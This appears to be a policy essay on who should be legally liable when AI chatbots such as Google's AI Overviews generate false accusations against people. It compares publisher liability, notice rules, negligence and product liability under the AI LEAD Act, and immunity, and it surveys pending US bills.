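A common principle in the economics of law is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. When a chatbot invents an accusation against a doctor, the doctor is seldom in that position, because they don't know about the accusation until someone else has read it. Users could check the answer, but many won't. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) cites Pew Research Center research in which Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared. If the claim is invented, there may also be no source to check.

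The company can prevent errors for all its users at once, for example by comparing each answer with the pages the chatbot fetched. If different companies train the model and run the service, the service operator is better placed to make that comparison, while the developer can train the model to guess less often.

The case is different when a chatbot accurately repeats a blog's false accusation, because the blogger can check the accusation more easily than the company can. But once the doctor sends the company a document that disproves it, the company can try with little effort to stop the chatbot from repeating the accusation.

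### Publisher liability

Schneier and Sanders want companies to answer for their chatbots as they would for human employees. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, so excusing the same mistakes when an AI makes them would reward companies for replacing their writers. They accept that AI lawyers, doctors or influencers may then be unprofitable, writing, "We're OK with this outcome." Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, also wants American courts to hold the companies responsible.

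In the United States, the comparison with employees supports a weaker rule than full publisher liability. A newspaper normally pays damages for a false story only if someone was at fault, and when a model invents a story there may be no careless employee. Schneier and Sanders also rely on a 2024 Canadian ruling that held Air Canada responsible for a discount its chatbot had promised, but they take it to show that companies owe a duty of care, which is closer to negligence.

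Their argument about the scale of the problem is stronger. They report tests from early 2026 in which Google's AI Overviews contained mistakes about 10% of the time. They calculate that, at more than 5 trillion searches a year, this produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, but that assumes every search produces an overview. If one search in five did, the figure would be about 3,200 a second, or 100 billion a year. Google's statement, quoted by Techdirt, that the "overwhelming majority" of responses are accurate is compatible with a 10% error rate.

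Most of the overviews' mistakes are harmless, so an overall error rate doesn't show how often they defame anyone. Suppose one wrong overview in a million defames someone, or 100,000 a year. If 1% of these led to claims that cost Google $100,000 each, it would pay $100 million a year, or a hundredth of a cent per overview, which it could easily afford.

But the claims would be concentrated in certain kinds of overview. Suppose one overview in 10,000 concerns a named person's alleged wrongdoing, and all the claims come from these. Each such overview would then cost $1, probably far more than it earns. A company would keep the feature but stop answering that kind of question, even though most of the answers were true. The assumed numbers could be badly wrong, but with a tenth as many claims the cost would still be 10 cents per overview.

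Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley warn in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that if a developer can't know in advance what its model will generate about people, liability may lead it to build systems that make only positive statements about them, or none. Such a system could conceal true information about a sexual predator. Schneier and Sanders, by contrast, hope that liability would force Google to make false accusations exceedingly rare. They cite the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google in Ontario because an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Google could prevent such errors by checking accusations against sources, but refusing to discuss them would be cheaper.

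Commentators have made similar predictions about the Munich judgment, which treated AI Overviews as Google's own statements. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects answer engines to answer more cautiously and stop naming businesses they could confuse with others. Techdirt suggests that Google could remove the overviews in Germany, but that chatbot companies might have to leave the country because generated answers are their whole service.

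These are forecasts, and companies' responses to earlier complaints offer mixed evidence for them. OpenAI blocked an Australian mayor's name, whereas some of Google's overviews began to distinguish the Munich publishers from the dubious business. Both changes came before the judgment, so they can't show its effect. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare answers to the same questions before and after the judgment, inside and outside Germany, and count refusals as well as errors.

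### Liability after a complaint

Volokh would require an AI company to act once someone reports a specific false statement. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley support a limited version of this rule for errors that persist. The company would not have to predict every false accusation its model might generate, and it would have little reason to withhold answers that nobody had complained about.

A pure notice rule mainly harms people who don't know what a chatbot has generated about them. A doctor who loses a job because an employer read a false answer can't complain in time and has no claim for that first answer.

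Notice rules can also lead companies to remove lawful material. In a 2006 study that Henderson and his co-authors cite, Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter examined copyright takedown notices, most of them sent to Google. In 30% of the notices, the claim raised an obvious question for a court, such as a clear fair-use defence. Businesses targeting apparent competitors sent 57% of the notices asking Google to remove search links. Urban and Quilter didn't measure how much lawful material was removed, so their study doesn't give an over-removal rate for chatbots.

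The rate could well be higher for accusations than for copyright. A copyright owner can produce the original work, whereas a company often can't tell whether an accusation is true. Copyright law also lets the person who posted the material object to its removal, but a chatbot's answer has no outside author to defend it. The company loses almost nothing by removing the answer and risks a lawsuit by keeping it.

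Requiring a court judgment before removal would reduce mistakes but place a heavy burden on the person complaining. It would not end abuse. In a 2021 article, Volokh documented people using forged court orders to get pages removed from search results, so a company would have to confirm each order with the court.

### Negligence and product liability

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley think American law should stop considering state of mind when an AI system generates a defamatory statement. They argue that the present rules can reward ignorance, because a company that studies its model's false statements creates evidence that it knew about them. They would make a company liable only if it didn't follow standard practices for reducing false statements when designing its system. For a search engine, one such practice might be not to rely on purely generative tools when it purports to identify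 things on the internet.

They also argue that a developer should not face greater liability for trying to remove its model's false output. They rely on a less-known part of Section 230, which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, and they read it broadly enough to cover false statements. Volokh and the law professor Adam Candeub read that part more narrowly.

This proposal gives companies a reason to prevent errors without requiring perfection, so they would have less reason to withhold true answers. But a person defamed by a well-designed system would get nothing. The list of practices could also go out of date quickly. In 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 generated a false statement that a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Version 4 did not, so a standard based on the older model would already have been too low.

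Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, prefer to treat AI systems as products. In a statement from the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hawley compares these systems to a defective toy car that injures a child. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, supports the senators' bill in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* because it puts responsibility on the companies that design AI systems.

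The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, includes "reputational injury" in its definition of harm, so it could cover false accusations. It would let a claimant sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The developer would also be liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if it had taken all possible care.

Several provisions would help someone like Mark Walters, who lost in Georgia partly because he had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. A court could infer a defect from the kind of incident that occurred, without proof of exactly what went wrong. Claimants would not need to have bought or licensed the product. They would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, whereas most states allow one to three years for defamation.

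The comparison with a toy car works poorly for accusations, however. An accusation can damage a reputation even when it is true, so the injury does not show that the product was defective. The bill does not make truth a defence. Read literally, it would let the man with the twenty-year-old theft conviction allege reputational injury from an accurate answer, though a court would probably reject the claim on constitutional grounds. One of the bill's findings states that the bill works "without implicating expressive speech", which is hard to reconcile with covering injuries usually caused by words.

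Bexis (2025), on a product-liability defence blog, objects to another imbalance. A system that broke an applicable safety rule would automatically count as defective, but compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favour. This would protect developers less than Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley's proposal, and leave them less certain that good practice will shield them from liability.

### Immunity

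The best argument for immunity is the one Masnick and Beadon make for websites, that the cost of a lawsuit can deter lawful speech even if the company would win. A chatbot company that could get cases dismissed early would have little legal reason to withhold true answers about named people. Immunity would also be the cheapest rule for new companies.

Few people now defend immunity for everything a model generates. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* associates Jess Miers with the argument for such broad immunity, which is that AI output mostly derives from other people's content. She has since described developers as at least partial creators of their chatbots' output. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, has proposed immunity for certain developers that meet set conditions.

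The objection for fabrications is that the injured person would have nobody to sue. Competition would not fully replace lawsuits, because the person defamed isn't the company's customer. Users may abandon a chatbot that gets train times wrong, but they may never discover that its accusation against a stranger is false.

Immunity is easier to justify when a chatbot quotes a blog and links to it, because the blogger remains liable. Even immunity limited to such cases could distort how companies design their systems. Henderson and his co-authors point out that a company might have immunity if its system copied dreadful passages word for word, but lose it by training the system to write something better.

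| Rule | Who bears the cost of a fabricated accusation | Can the person sue? | Lawful answers withheld | Effect on small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher liability | The company | Yes, from the first answer | Probably many about alleged wrongdoing | One large claim could close the business |
| Liability after notice | The person, until the company has had time to act | Only over repetitions | Some true answers that people complain about | They need staff to assess complaints |
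| Negligence or product liability | The company, if it was careless or the product was defective | Yes, but usually with expert evidence | Depends on how clear the standard is | High fixed costs for testing and records |
| Immunity | The person | No, unless a user or another source is responsible | Fewest | Lightest burden |

### Small and open-weight developers

Liability costs rise with the number of answers a company gives, but many prevention costs do not. On the assumptions above, Google would face 1,000 claims a year from a trillion overviews, and a company that gave a billion answers would face one. The cost per answer would be the same, but Google could treat the claims as a routine expense, while a single $100,000 claim might bankrupt a small company without insurance.

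Prevention favours large companies more clearly. If a system for checking accusations cost $20 million a year, a company that gave a trillion answers a year would pay 0.002 cents per answer, while one that gave a billion would pay 2 cents. A negligence standard based on what the largest companies do could therefore push smaller ones out of the market, unless they could buy the same checks cheaply from a supplier. A lower standard for small companies would keep more of them in business, but a false accusation from a small company's chatbot can do as much harm as one from a large company's.

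Open-weight developers have a further problem because they can't see or correct the answers that other people's copies generate. The AI LEAD Act has no exemption for them or for small companies. It would excuse a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, but only if the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably expected the modification and it changed the system's purpose or use. Ordinary fine-tuning might not qualify, since developers release weights partly so that others can adapt them.

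Under the bill, whoever used or operated a model could be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, so an injured person would usually still have someone to sue. A small American company running a foreign open-weight model might therefore have to pay damages for design choices it did not make. It could avoid that risk by licensing a model from a large American developer, because a court would normally dismiss the claim against it if the developer was in the case and able to pay. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent living in the United States before making a system available there. Volunteers who publish weights for free might not do this.

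### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

The First Amendment limits how far American lawmakers can go with any of these rules. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of them proceed. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive that output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's early view.

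Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley see some merit in the argument that AI output isn't protected speech because no human wrote it, but they expect that argument to fail. Users' interests are a good reason to protect it. Someone choosing a surgeon has the same interest in a true answer about past malpractice whether it comes from a newspaper or a chatbot.

That interest also weakens the three scholars' proposal to drop state-of-mind requirements. They argue that the constitutional limits on defamation claims fit AI systems less well because these systems have no state of mind. But the Supreme Court adopted the actual malice rule largely because fear of lawsuits can make speakers withhold true statements, and the same fear can lead a company to restrict its chatbot. A clear protection for careful design might reduce that fear enough, but the Court would have to accept it as a substitute for the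 actual malice rule, because Congress can't abolish a constitutional rule by statute.

Newspapers can be liable for defamation even though their speech is protected, so the dispute over whether a chatbot's answers count as speech matters more for true information. In 1975 the US Supreme Court held that a state could not penalise a broadcaster for accurately reporting a name from public court records. If a chatbot's answers count as speech, an American law requiring companies to hide the man's conviction would probably fail for similar reasons. The Munich court, by contrast, called AI research tools "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

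### Proposals in Congress

Congress has considered versions of most of these rules, but many recent proposals concern AI agents that hack computer systems rather than chatbots that make false statements.

| Proposal | Main effect | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Removes Section 230 as a defence to claims based on generative AI | Blocked in the Senate; lapsed in January 2025 |
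| AI LEAD Act | Product liability, including for reputational injury | Introduced in September 2025; no further by August 2026 |
| RISE Act | Conditional immunity for certain developers | Introduced in 2025; no further by August 2026 |
| Bill to end Section 230 | Ends the protection for all online services | Reintroduced in December 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | A duty of care for developers; also ends Section 230 | Discussion draft in March 2026 |
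| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Makes it easier for third parties to sue over harm by AI agents | Draft in October 2026 |

Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the first of these on 14 June 2023 (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, 2023). Nolan reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* called it so poorly drafted that it would "make a mess of the entire internet". A claimant would still have had to prove defamation, including fault, so the bill alone would not have made developers liable. But it could have removed protection from an AI search tool that only quoted a blog.

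On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed both the AI LEAD Act and Lummis's RISE Act as only introduced. Either bill will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

Ending Section 230 would be a blunt way to deal with chatbots. It would also expose websites that host other people's posts to liability, and the law may not protect chatbots anyway. Fight for the Future's *With 230 repeal bill, Dems target 2026 as year online protest organizing* (2025) argues that people depend on the law to organise protests and share information about abortion. PYMNTS reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would also end Section 230. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the draft's duty to prevent foreseeable harm as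 a move towards product liability.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but that experts doubt existing law covers agents acting on their own. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make both developers and operators liable for hacking. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Republicans on the panel other than Hawley stressed competition with China. A week later, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act.

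The case for strict liability is stronger for hacking by AI agents than for accusations by chatbots. A company that stops its chatbot from discussing misconduct deprives people of lawful information, but it can stop its agents from breaking into hospitals without that loss.

States could also act. A bill before the Maryland General Assembly in 2026 includes reputational injury in its definition of harm, much as the AI LEAD Act does. But Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a federal duty of care that would override state AI laws. Defamation is mostly state law, so a broadly worded override could remove existing claims against AI companies unless Congress expressly preserved them.
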